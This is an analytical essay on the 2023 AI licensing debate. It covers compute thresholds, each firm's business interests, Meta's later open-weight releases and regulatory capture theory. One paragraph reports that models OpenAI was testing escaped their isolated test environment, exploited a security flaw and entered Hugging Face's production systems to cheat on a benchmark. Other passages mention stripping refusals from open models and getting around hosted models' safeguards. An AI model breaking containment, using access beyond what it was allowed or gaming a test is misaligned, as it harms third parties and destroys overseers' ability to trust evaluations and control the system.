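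Its best argument against the threshold was that the worst existing harms came from small models. It considered fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent, the "most serious and pressing" risk of new foundation models. The models it worried about most were far below the proposed thresholds, so a license for frontier models would not have covered them, and a group with moderate resources could train one from scratch. But Microsoft and Anthropic had proposed their rules for different dangers, such as biological weapons. A license could still have been needed for those, even though it would not have been enough to prevent all serious harms.

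### Published weights also reach malicious users

Someone who wants help writing malicious software can retrain an open model until it stops refusing, without anyone else finding out. Biden's executive order listed the removal of safeguards among the "substantial security risks" of published weights, but also included their benefits for innovation.

O'Brien's report on the AI Alliance quoted several critics who made similar points. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, thought people could already use open models to spread disinformation during elections. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, called it "completely irresponsible" to release such models without guardrails. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had worried in April about a more distant danger, that an AI system might learn to set up its own biological laboratory. He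 also admitted that companies had commercial reasons to keep their models closed.

Zuckerberg answered such criticism by saying that Meta built safeguards into its models and worked with cloud providers, which added filters to the versions that "most people will actually use". These measures protect ordinary users from harmful output but do little about malicious users, who can run the version without filters.

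The comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, programmers fix it, and Linux users install the fix because the hole endangers them. A flaw that lets an AI model help with a crime endangers other people, so a criminal using the model has no reason to install a safer version.

LeCun replied that current models were too limited to be very dangerous. This was a better defense of Llama 2, and Amodei had said something similar about the open models of the time. But somebody has to judge whether it is still true of each new model.

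Hugging Face conceded more than Meta. Delangue wrote in his testimony that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and the company told the House of Lords that a fully open model "risks misuse". But it argued that closed models have their own risks, because outside experts cannot examine them properly. Researchers at the University of Maryland, for example, were able to use Meta's open model OPT to develop a way of marking AI-generated text so that software can recognize it. Hugging Face did not think openness made a model safe, so it recommended combining documentation with gating and moderation.

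In 2024 it tried to specify when publishing a model's weights increases the danger. Any model adds to the danger if it enables a new kind of attack or makes an old one cheaper, and the attacker could not have built a suitable model alone. Published weights are more dangerous than a hosted model only if three more things are true: the attacker needs to retrain the model in ways the hosting company does not allow, software can easily recognize the malicious output, and the hosted model's safeguards withstand simple tricks. Otherwise the attacker could use the hosted model.

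This argument depends on closed models having poor safeguards. It was fair in 2024, when users regularly got hosted models to answer requests they were meant to refuse. But as companies get better at detecting and blocking misuse of the models they host, the published weights of an equally capable model become relatively more dangerous.

Hugging Face also thought that governments did not need open models for hostile purposes, since they would probably prefer to build their own. Reuters partly contradicted this in November 2024, when it reported that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for military purposes. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the use unauthorized, but it had no practical way to stop people who already had the weights.

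### Meta's position in 2025 and 2026

Zuckerberg began to reconsider in July 2025, when he wrote in a public letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. This was consistent with what he said in 2023, that he would think again at about this point. But a company that simply wanted to keep a valuable model to itself could have given the same explanation.

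That month Meta also refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. LeCun, Meta's best-known defender of open release, left at the end of the year to start his own company. Meta's next important model was closed. The company announced it on April 8, 2026, in *Introducing Muse Spark*, as the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs.

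Meta would not say whether it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it released the model in September, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin pointed out that publishing them would not have freed Meta from the main European rules. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption does not cover frontier models.

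Six weeks later Meta published a large model after all, announcing it on October 15 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta designed it for writing code and acting as an agent. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training and found that it met the thresholds of the company's own risk framework. Meta said the model was less capable than its Muse Wonder, which had come out three days earlier, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

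Meta kept one part of its 2023 policy: it decided for itself which of its models were safe to publish, and it did not need anyone's approval to publish them.

The release also shows how little a license for data centers could do about an open model after publication. Meta advertised that people could run Muse Spark Open on Apple desktop computers, and AiSeek cited Apple's figure of more than 36 tokens a second on four of them, which is several times faster than most people read. Training a model like this still takes a large data center, where an operator could check for a license, but people can use the published model without a data center.

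Meta remains willing to make voluntary promises. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Meta and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This was a step toward carrying out the voluntary AI accord that companies had signed with President Trump in September. As in 2023, Meta accepted checks on its work that did not give the government a veto.

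### Hugging Face's position in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face has concentrated on getting government support for open models. In March 2025, while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, Hugging Face (2025) asked it to reserve some publicly funded computing power for open-source projects, help small developers obtain good training data and give NIST a larger role in bringing experts together. By then its website had 7 million users and more than 1.5 million public models. The company again recommended strong documentation standards and did not discuss licensing.

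In July 2026, Hugging Face joined Meta, IBM, Microsoft and other companies in signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter in favor of published weights. Nvidia's version lists them all among the first 25 signers. Microsoft's version (2026) has a longer list, which also includes Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Several companies that had taken opposite sides on licensing in 2023 now agreed that the government should avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

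The signers admitted that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that prohibition was still the wrong response, because attackers would use advanced AI anyway and defenders needed models of similar ability. They added that if people relied on a few closed models, a failure in any one of them could do great damage.

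They also wanted protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". That principle is sensible for products that a company can recall but poor for published weights, because after a model causes serious harm, anyone who wants to repeat the harm can keep using it. Requiring a license before release is meant to prevent this, although it would also delay or block models that turn out to be harmless.

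That month, some models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment, found an unknown security flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems in order to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) treated the attack as a test of Amodei's warning that nobody can revoke or update weights after their release. The attack supports both sides. Keeping the models on OpenAI's own computers did not prevent it, as the signers of the letter might have predicted. But OpenAI could at least stop running them, which no developer could do with a published model that behaved the same way.

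The harm that Hugging Face had called the most pressing in 2024 later became a problem on its own website. On July 28, 2026, WIRED reported that people were using tools there to make fake nude images. Two days later, the Joint Economic Committee of Congress (2026) sent Delangue a letter asking how the company prevented this and how victims could report it. The committee also asked whether Hugging Face, the person who had set up the tool or the developer of the model was responsible for preventing misuse of Spaces, the part of the website where people can use AI tools without downloading them. Hugging Face hosts these tools and can shut them down, whereas a publisher has no control over copies of a model on other people's computers.

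## What each firm sold in 2023, and what a license would have cost it

In 2023 Meta made almost all of its money from advertising and gave its language models away. Microsoft rented out computers that other companies ran their models on. The same license would have burdened the two companies in different ways, and could have brought Microsoft new business.

### Five businesses

| Firm | Size | What it sold | Trained a frontier model? | Sold cloud computing? | Published large language models? |
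|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $212 billion in revenue in the year to June 2023 | Software and cloud services, including access to OpenAI's models | Through OpenAI | Yes | Only small ones |
| Anthropic | Revenue of about $87 million a year in early 2024 | Access to its Claude models | Yes | No, it bought computing | No |
| IBM | $62 billion in revenue in 2023 | Software, consulting and mainframe computers | No | Yes, on a smaller scale | Not until 2024 |
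| Meta | $135 billion in revenue in 2023 | Advertising | No, but it was not far behind | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Raised $235 million in August 2023 | Paid accounts, computing and support for its website's users | No | It resold other companies' computing | Yes, with partners |

Microsoft did not train GPT-4 but had a large stake in its success. It had invested at least $10 billion in OpenAI (Confino 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). OpenAI's sales were running at about $200 million a year in early 2023, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, as repeated on the reference site Longterm Wiki. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, offered customers both GPT-4 and Llama 2, so Microsoft earned money from closed and open models.

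Anthropic's revenue in the table comes from the same estimates. The company spent far more than it earned. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists $433 million for computing in 2023. Investors made up the difference. Google bought a stake early in the year, and Anthropic had raised more than $1 billion by the time Dario Amodei testified in July. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September, and Google promised up to $2 billion more in October. Amazon eventually invested about $8 billion, in installments, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon and Google also sold Anthropic its computing power, so a rule for data centers would have affected Anthropic through them.

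IBM sold AI to other businesses through watsonx, a platform it launched in 2023. Its own Granite models had 13 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as the largest Llama 2 model. IBM kept those weights private at first and promised customers legal protection against intellectual property claims, according to IBM Research's *Granite Foundation Models* (2024). But watsonx also offered Llama 2 and models from Hugging Face, so part of IBM's product depended on what other companies published.

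Meta let most companies use Llama 2 commercially for free. The model was good but not at the frontier. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that the largest version scored 68.9 percent on a broad test of knowledge, close to the 70.0 percent of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but well below GPT-4's 86.4 percent. It was much worse than GPT-4 at writing code, scoring 29.9 percent to GPT-4's 67.0 percent.

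Hugging Face ran the website where much of this sharing took place. Perrigo wrote in TIME in 2023 that users had uploaded 100,000 new models in six months. Google, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM joined Hugging Face's August funding round, which valued it at $4.5 billion. Hugging Face defended open models, but Google and Amazon also backed a company that wanted compulsory tests. Hugging Face's best-known language model was BLOOM, which came from the BigScience project. The French government, Hugging Face and the contributors' own organizations paid for it, according to *Stronger Together* (2023).

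### Who would have paid for each condition

The conditions below come from Microsoft's plan, and Anthropic's tests shared most of them.

| Condition | Who already did much of it | Who would pay | Who could earn from it | Who could not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Nobody | Developers, but very little | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tests before release | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Developers | Outside testers | Nobody, though loose collaborations would struggle |
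| Monitoring and customer checks | Companies that hosted models | The company that deals with the user | Companies that host models | Meta and Hugging Face, for published weights |
| A licensed data center | Large cloud companies came closest | Data center owners, and their customers through higher prices | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Perhaps small operators |
| Waiting for approval | Nobody | Every applicant | Companies with approved models already on sale | Nobody |

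Notice of a training run would have cost almost nothing, since a developer has to plan the run anyway.

Testing costs more, but the leading developers were already paying for it. Before GPT-4 and Claude came out, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether they could act on their own in dangerous ways, such as becoming hard to shut down. According to Microsoft, it found that they could not. Meta hired outsiders to attack Llama 2, and it held back a version with 34 billion weights because it had not had enough time to test that version, according to Touvron and colleagues. A testing requirement would have added little to these companies' costs unless the government's tests were much harder than their own.

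A more basic problem for BLOOM would have been finding someone to hold the license and answer to the regulator for years, because hundreds of researchers from many institutions built the model. Hugging Face might have taken on that role, but it would then have been responsible for work it only partly controlled.

A license that required monitoring could have helped companies that hosted their own models, because Meta and Hugging Face could not monitor how people used published weights. If a license kept a strong open model off the market, some of its users would have paid for GPT-4, Claude or a model on watsonx instead. IBM might have gained some customers this way, but it would have lost the open models it offered alongside its own.

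The data center license would have applied first to Microsoft, but it was also the condition most likely to earn Microsoft money, because developers without their own data centers would have had to rent space in licensed ones. Meta and IBM would have needed licenses too, since they trained Llama 2 and Granite on their own hardware. The license would also have left a gap, because an American regulator could not have inspected or closed the supercomputer used to train BLOOM. *BLOOM* (2022), a paper by the project's members, reports that they trained the model over about three and a half months on Jean Zay, which the French government funds.

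AI computing power became more concentrated without any licensing requirement. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A license might have sped this up, but the cost of chips and electricity was already contributing to it.

Waiting for approval could easily have been the most expensive condition of a license. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, mostly researchers at Stanford University, cited a median of 10.1 months for the FDA to review a standard drug application in 2018 in their law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They doubted that such timelines would suit frontier models. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023 and Claude 2 in July, so a review of that length would have kept the first model off the market until long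 after its replacement was ready. Anthropic was spending an average of $36 million a month on computing. It could have used the computers for other work during a review, but it would have had less revenue to pay for them.

Updates would have added to the delay. Guha and colleagues asked how much a model should have to change before its developer must apply again. IBM made its second Granite model by training the first on another 1.5 trillion tokens, more than it had originally received. A regulator could reasonably have called the result an update or a new model. The FDA has begun to let medical device makers get planned changes approved in advance. That could work for routine chatbot improvements, but it would work less well for changes whose effects the developer cannot predict.

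### Which models a compute threshold would have covered

These costs would not have mattered to a company whose models fell below the threshold for a license. The table estimates the operations used to train each model at six per weight per token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. It compares these estimates with 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order.

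| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 13B, first version | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | About 1,300 times |
| IBM Granite 13B, second version | 13 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 | About 500 times |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | About 260 times |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | About 120 times |
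| GPT-4 | Not published | Not published | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | About 5 times |

OpenAI did not publish the figures needed for the formula, so Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI rates the estimate as imprecise, but GPT-4 would still fall below the threshold if the estimate were off by a factor of two.

The formula is also rough, but hardware records give similar results. IBM Research reported training the first Granite model on 256 chips for 1,056 hours, with each chip performing 120 trillion operations a second. That comes to 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about 50% more than the formula gives. One passage in the same report puts the training data at 1.25 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, which would explain part of the gap. Meta used 1.72 million chip-hours to train Llama 2 70B. Even if every chip had always run at its theoretical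 top speed, the total would have been 1.9 × 10^24 operations, about a fiftieth of the threshold.

A licensing threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered any 2023 model from Meta, IBM or BigScience. It would not have covered GPT-4 either, so the companies asking for licenses could also have released their existing models without one. The objectors must have been worried about later models, a lower threshold or the precedent.

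A lower threshold was possible, since nobody had agreed on a number. But a law could also have covered GPT-4 without covering Llama 2, because GPT-4 took about 25 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations falls between the two.

Meta had more reason to worry about its later models. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, 45 times as many as Llama 2 70B. If Congress had set a licensing threshold in 2023 that covered GPT-4, it would have covered Meta's main open model a year later, but a threshold of 10^26 operations would not have.

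Both explanations fit IBM less well, because its own models were so small. It might have worried about the larger open models it offered to customers. It might also have feared setting a precedent, since an agency that licenses a few frontier models can later ask for power over smaller ones. Hugging Face had the same two reasons for concern, as it distributed far more models than it helped to build.

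### How the threshold looked by 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer that started with Llama 2 70B in July 2023 would reach 10^26 operations three years later.

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model to exceed the threshold was probably Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Anthropic may have followed in May with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but labels that figure speculative. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

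In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A licensing agency that expected to review a handful of models would have faced a growing queue or had to raise its threshold. Raising the threshold would keep the number of applicants small but exempt models the agency had considered dangerous enough to license a few years earlier.

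The data centers have grown too. Lee (2025) reported in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by late 2025 the largest one could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. About five such runs add up to the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it could reach that total in roughly a week. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to less than a day.

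Open models may still be below the licensing threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its weights at a time, and the formula counts only those. The model would have needed almost 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, or 200 times as many as Llama 2. The formula leaves out later training by trial and error, which can be substantial, so the model may still exceed the threshold. But a design that saves computing power can also keep a large model from needing a license.

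### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Some costs of a license would hardly depend on a company's size. A developer needs lawyers, security staff and testers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose these cost $10 million a year, a figure invented for this example.

| Firm | Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $212 billion | 0.005% |
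| Meta | $135 billion | 0.007% |
| IBM | $62 billion | 0.016% |
| A firm with $100 million | $100 million | 10% |
| A firm with $10 million | $10 million | 100% |

A license would have been a negligible expense for Microsoft, which already had almost 350 people working on responsible AI in 2023. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would have cost about $70 million a year. A company with $100 million in revenue might have had to spend most of its profit to get a license, and a smaller one could not have applied.

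However, revenue is a poor measure of what a start-up can afford when investors fund most of its spending. The $10 million would have been more than a tenth of Anthropic's annual revenue but only 2 percent of what it spent on computing in 2023. Anthropic could therefore have afforded a license that would have been too expensive for a company with the same sales but no rich backers.

Comparing the cost of the license with the cost of training the model is more useful. The essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* gives a price of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour for renting one of the chips that Meta used. At those prices, the final training run would have cost $2.5 million to $7 million for Llama 2 70B and $1.6 million to $4.4 million for BLOOM. The $10 million license would have cost more than the computing in both cases. Few universities or small companies would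 train a model like this if a license more than doubled the cost.

A run of 10^26 operations with the same chips and efficiency would have taken about 205 million chip-hours and cost roughly $300 million to $840 million. The license would have added 1 to 3 percent to that cost. Anyone who can pay for such a run can pay for the license, and a threshold at that size would exempt everyone else. Exempting small developers therefore removes much of the effect in the table, at least for direct costs.

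This protection weakens if the threshold stays the same for years. Spending on large training runs has grown 2.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI, while compute has grown about twice as fast. If cheaper computing explains the whole difference, the price of an operation has roughly halved each year, and a run at the threshold would cost about $40 million to $100 million by 2026. The $10 million license would then add a noticeable 10 to 25 percent to a start-up's cost.

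### What research on other licenses suggests

Guha and colleagues expected licensing to favor established companies, partly because of what happened in medicine. They cited a median cost of $1.14 billion to bring a new drug to market. That figure is a poor measure of what a license alone costs, because it includes research, much of which a company would have to do even without the FDA. They also cited a study of new high-risk medical devices, which found that the only meaningful competition came from companies already in the market. This is more relevant to whether licensing favors established companies, though such devices are expensive to develop for other reasons too.

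A 2015 White House report found that licensing an occupation reduced employment in it, but some studies of health care found that licensing improved the quality of service. Likewise, an AI license that kept some companies out could still be worth having if those companies were the careless ones.

The article's best argument against a compute threshold is that small models can catch up with large ones. Its example is ThirdAI, a company that said it had matched GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, with 160 times less computing. GPT-2 XL was tiny by 2023 standards, and such a large reduction may not be possible for frontier models. But if models below the threshold do gain dangerous abilities, a regulator could catch them only by lowering the threshold, which would then cover the small developers the exemption was meant to protect.

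Congress could exempt small companies instead of small training runs. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed something like this in July 2023, with a license for "dominant" platforms above certain thresholds for users and sales. The cost would then fall only on companies that could afford it. Guha and colleagues objected that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so such a test can miss the company that builds the next important model.

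Other critics of licensing supported different kinds of regulation. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called a license impractical and anti-competitive but supported enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator, which would also require lawyers and testers. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the law review article, acknowledged that many of the same concerns apply to disclosure, registration and audits. IBM's proposed impact assessments and Hugging Face's proposed documentation rules would also have had fixed costs, though probably smaller than a license's, and neither would have made developers wait for permission.

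A threshold also doesn't protect small companies that depend on a large company's model. A start-up that adapted Llama 2 for hospitals in 2023 would not have needed a license itself or paid for Meta's training run. But if Meta's next model had needed a license and the regulator had refused to let Meta publish it, the start-up would have had to keep using Llama 2 or pay a company such as OpenAI for a better model.

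## What the capture reading predicts, and how the five firms fit it

IBM's executives and Yann LeCun accused their rivals of regulatory capture without testing the charge. The economic theory behind this capture reading of the 2023 debate predicts which companies should have wanted licensing, and those predictions can be proved wrong.

### Why an industry may want regulation

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually seek out the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but scholars now identify the idea with him.

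Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, began with limits on oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He asked why refiners had not demanded cash instead, and answered that they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. For example, a federal board had not let any new major airline start since 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling although the government received more than 5,000 applications a year.

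Stigler's closest parallel to the dispute over open models is the contest between railroads and trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more, because only trucks in the second group competed with the railroad. A license that required monitoring would similarly have burdened published models most, and those models competed with the ones that companies kept on their own servers.

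He did not expect the largest companies to get everything they wanted, because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest oil refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest. An industry that wants a barrier to entry may therefore have to exempt small firms, so the exemptions that Sam Altman and Microsoft proposed are consistent with the capture reading.

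Organized opponents can also delay or block licensing. Stigler found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population took longer to license veterinarians, whose customers were livestock farmers. Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were at least as well organized as those farmers, so his theory is also consistent with the failure of licensing in 2023.

A license that helps established companies can still be good policy. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version of the theory. The FDA's requirements, for instance, may protect patients even though large drug makers can afford them far more easily than small ones.

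### When a costly rule is profitable

Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries, but the AI companies disagreed with one another. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a company gains from a rule that raises its competitors' costs. A company that tries to ruin rivals by cutting prices loses money first and may never recover it. Raising their costs instead benefits it immediately, even if they survive.

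Salop and Scheffman modeled a dominant company and many small rivals. A rule raises the rivals' marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. They supply less, the price rises, and the dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. The condition is:

(rise in own average cost) ÷ (rise in rivals' marginal cost) < 1 ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × r))

Here m is the dominant company's share of the market. If the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy d percent less and rivals supply r percent more. Suppose the company has half the market, d is 1 and r is 2. The right side is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ (0.5 × 2)), or one half. If a license adds $4 to the rivals' cost per unit, the price rises by $2, and the dominant company gains as long as its own cost per unit rises by less than $2.

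A company can therefore profit from a rule that costs it money, so Microsoft's willingness to get licenses for its own data centers does not disprove the capture reading. A fixed cost, such as lawyers' salaries, by contrast, does not change the cost of producing one more unit, but it may drive some rivals out and discourage others from entering.

Salop and Scheffman also noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company that wants it almost nothing. Among the requirements proposed in 2023, the duty to monitor users is the closest to such a standard, because OpenAI and Anthropic could have met it and Meta could not have.

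The theory predicts that a firm will support a license that would hurt its rivals more than itself, and oppose one that would hurt itself more. The prediction fails if a firm asks for a license that would mostly burden itself, or fights one that would mostly burden its competitors.

The capture reading leaves out one case. Salop and Scheffman showed that a cost that falls equally on every company can raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers cannot enter the market and customers have few alternatives. If the reading included this case, it could explain support for almost any license, so it would no longer predict much.

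### Testing four attributes

Congress never passed a licensing law, so nobody can measure how much one would have harmed each company. The test has to use company attributes that should have made a license more or less harmful.

| Firm | Large? | Trained frontier models? | Sold computing? | Published large language models? | Stance on a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, through OpenAI | Yes | No, only small ones | For |
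| Anthropic | No | Yes | No | No | For, in substance |
| IBM | Yes | No | Yes | No, not until 2024 | Against |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes | Against |
| Hugging Face | No | No | No, it resold other companies' | Yes | Against |

The last column simplifies the positions. Anthropic never used the word "license" for its tests. Neither Meta nor Hugging Face told Congress that it opposed licensing, but both preferred rules that did not require government permission.

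Critics of "Big Tech" usually focus on company size. A fixed cost hurts small companies most, so if size explained companies' positions, large ones would have supported a license and small ones would have opposed it. Microsoft and Hugging Face fit this prediction, but the other three firms don't. Meta could have afforded any license Congress was likely to create, yet it defended a system without one. Anthropic had less than a thousandth of Meta's revenue, yet it asked for strict tests.

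Whether a firm sold computing power predicts its position on licensing only slightly better. Microsoft might have gained customers from a license for data centers, but so might IBM, which opposed licensing. Anthropic rented its computing and would have paid part of the cost. Microsoft's interest was also mixed. Stigler observed that butter producers want less margarine but more bread, because people eat butter with bread. Similarly, open models competed with GPT-4 but also brought Microsoft business when customers rented its computers to run them.

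Whether a company published its models' weights predicts four of the five stances. IBM is the exception, because it opposed licensing before it had published a language model. The attribute fits all five if it also includes companies that depended on other companies' published models, as IBM did when it offered Llama 2 on watsonx. Microsoft offered Llama 2 too, but arguably did not depend on it because it had GPT-4. That distinction is reasonable, but it is easier to draw when one already knows which side each company took.

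Among the five firms, those that trained frontier models supported licensing and the others opposed it. This holds without widening the category, provided that OpenAI's models count as Microsoft's. The pattern is odd, however, because the supporters volunteered to apply for licenses that the opponents would not have needed, at least at first. The opponents' models, Llama 2, Granite and BLOOM, were all far below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

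The capture reading can explain why frontier developers supported licensing if a license would have kept future competitors from the frontier. But a company that trains the most capable models also sees their dangerous abilities first, and may ask for rules because of what it has seen. Both explanations predict this support, so the five firms' perfect fit does not favor either.

### IBM and Anthropic

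IBM had business reasons both to support and to oppose a license for frontier models. The license would have helped IBM by adding to OpenAI's costs without applying to IBM's small Granite models, which competed with GPT-4 for business customers. But if a regulator had stopped Meta from publishing a stronger Llama, IBM would have had little to offer customers who needed a more capable model, while Microsoft could still have sold them GPT-4. Which effect would have been larger depends on where Congress set the threshold and how the regulator treated open models.

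The dates fit the second account fairly well. IBM hardened its position on licensing between Christina Montgomery's testimony in May 2023 and Krishna's statement in September, the same months in which Meta released Llama 2 and IBM invested in Hugging Face. However, Montgomery had already opposed a single AI regulator in May, before Llama 2 came out, and by September the senators had a licensing proposal for IBM to object to.

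IBM's opposition to licensing could have protected a plan to publish its own language models, but it had no existing business in publishing them. Its commercial interest in open software was much older. O'Brien noted that IBM had been an early supporter of the Linux operating system in the 1990s and described the dispute over open AI as part of a longer competition.

Anthropic is harder to explain. Compulsory tests would have cost it relatively little, since it already tested its models, and might have kept strong open models off the market. The capture reading would predict that Anthropic would support such tests if Meta was its main rival.

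Anthropic's closest rivals, though, were OpenAI and Google, which also kept their best models on their own servers and had more money. They could have passed the same tests at least as easily. Anthropic depended on investors and one family of models, so a long wait for approval would probably have hurt it more than Google, which had advertising revenue to support it.

Dario Amodei's warning to the Senate that a slowdown might be necessary is also hard to reconcile with the capture reading. The warning could still be self-interested if Anthropic expected to fall behind and wanted time to catch up, or if it thought its own models would pass while others failed. His testimony contains no evidence of either motive. On the plain version of the prediction, Anthropic counts against the capture reading, even though it has the attribute that best fits that reading.

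### How easily five firms produce a pattern

Stigler compared truck weight limits in 48 states, and his three measures of economic interest explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. He also compared the dates when states licensed 11 occupations, but he admitted that those results were not robust. A comparison of five companies is much weaker evidence than either.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the five companies has some meaningless attribute. The five tosses have 2^5, or 32, equally likely results. The attribute separates supporters from opponents exactly in two of them, one where only Microsoft and Anthropic have it and one where only the other three do. Both count because people can usually find a reason for a pattern in either direction. The chance of a perfect fit is therefore 2/32, or about 6 percent.

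A perfect fit would be fairly impressive for a single attribute chosen in advance. With four independent attributes, the probability that at least one fits perfectly by chance is 1 − (30/32)^4, or about 23 percent. Adding a fifth, such as dependence on other companies' published models, raises it to about 28 percent.

The real attributes are not independent. A company that sells access to a frontier model has an obvious reason not to publish its weights, so those two attributes partly overlap, and the true chance for the four is probably somewhat lower than 23 percent. But redefining an attribute after a near miss makes a perfect fit more likely, because it allows another try.

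The stances also depend on judgment, and the results change with them.

| How the stances are coded | For | Against | Chance that one meaningless attribute fits | Chance that at least one of four fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic supports licensing | 2 | 3 | 6% | 23% |
| Anthropic is neither for nor against | 1 | 3 | 13% | 41% |
| Only Microsoft and IBM took a clear position | 1 | 1 | 50% | 94% |

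Leaving Anthropic out is defensible because Amodei never asked for a license by name. Microsoft is then the only supporter, so any attribute unique to Microsoft fits perfectly. Training frontier models still fits, but so does having headquarters in Washington state. If Anthropic instead counts as an opponent because it proposed an alternative to licensing, none of the four attributes fits.

The strictest coding includes only the companies that plainly endorsed or rejected a license in their own names, which leaves Microsoft and IBM. Almost any two companies differ in some way that could explain their disagreement.

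### Interest as a match and interest as a cause

Even a perfect fit among hundreds of companies would not show that business interests caused their positions. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars of regulation, define capture as regulation that repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), they wrote that capture is very hard for scholars to show, and that several generations of research relied on associations between interests and outcomes. The Tobin Project, a research organization, also considers such simple correlations inadequate for rigorous analysis.

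By Carpenter and Moss's definition, nobody captured AI licensing in 2023, because there was no licensing law to direct away from the public interest. Companies may still have tried to, and whether they did depends on their reasons.

A good argument can happen to suit the company that makes it. Economists call one version of this "Bootleggers and Baptists", because bans on Sunday liquor sales suited both Baptists, who objected to the sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the theory to AI and gave safety advocates the role of the Baptists. Stuart Russell, a university professor, supported licensing at the hearing where Amodei testified. His support shows that someone without a model to protect reached the same conclusion, though it does not prove that any company was sincere.

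In this case the same company can be both bootlegger and Baptist. Microsoft may have believed that powerful models needed oversight and also noticed that oversight would bring customers to its data centers. If the belief alone would have led it to support licensing, the commercial benefit isn't needed to explain its position, but outsiders cannot tell which motive was necessary.

The companies that opposed licensing had business interests too. Meta wanted to keep publishing its models, Hugging Face needed models to host, and IBM's preferred rules would have put most of the duties on its customers. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes companies that complain of capture to avoid regulation. If self-interest discredits Microsoft's case for a license, it discredits Krishna's case against one just as much, and Congress still has to decide whether a license would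 make people safer.

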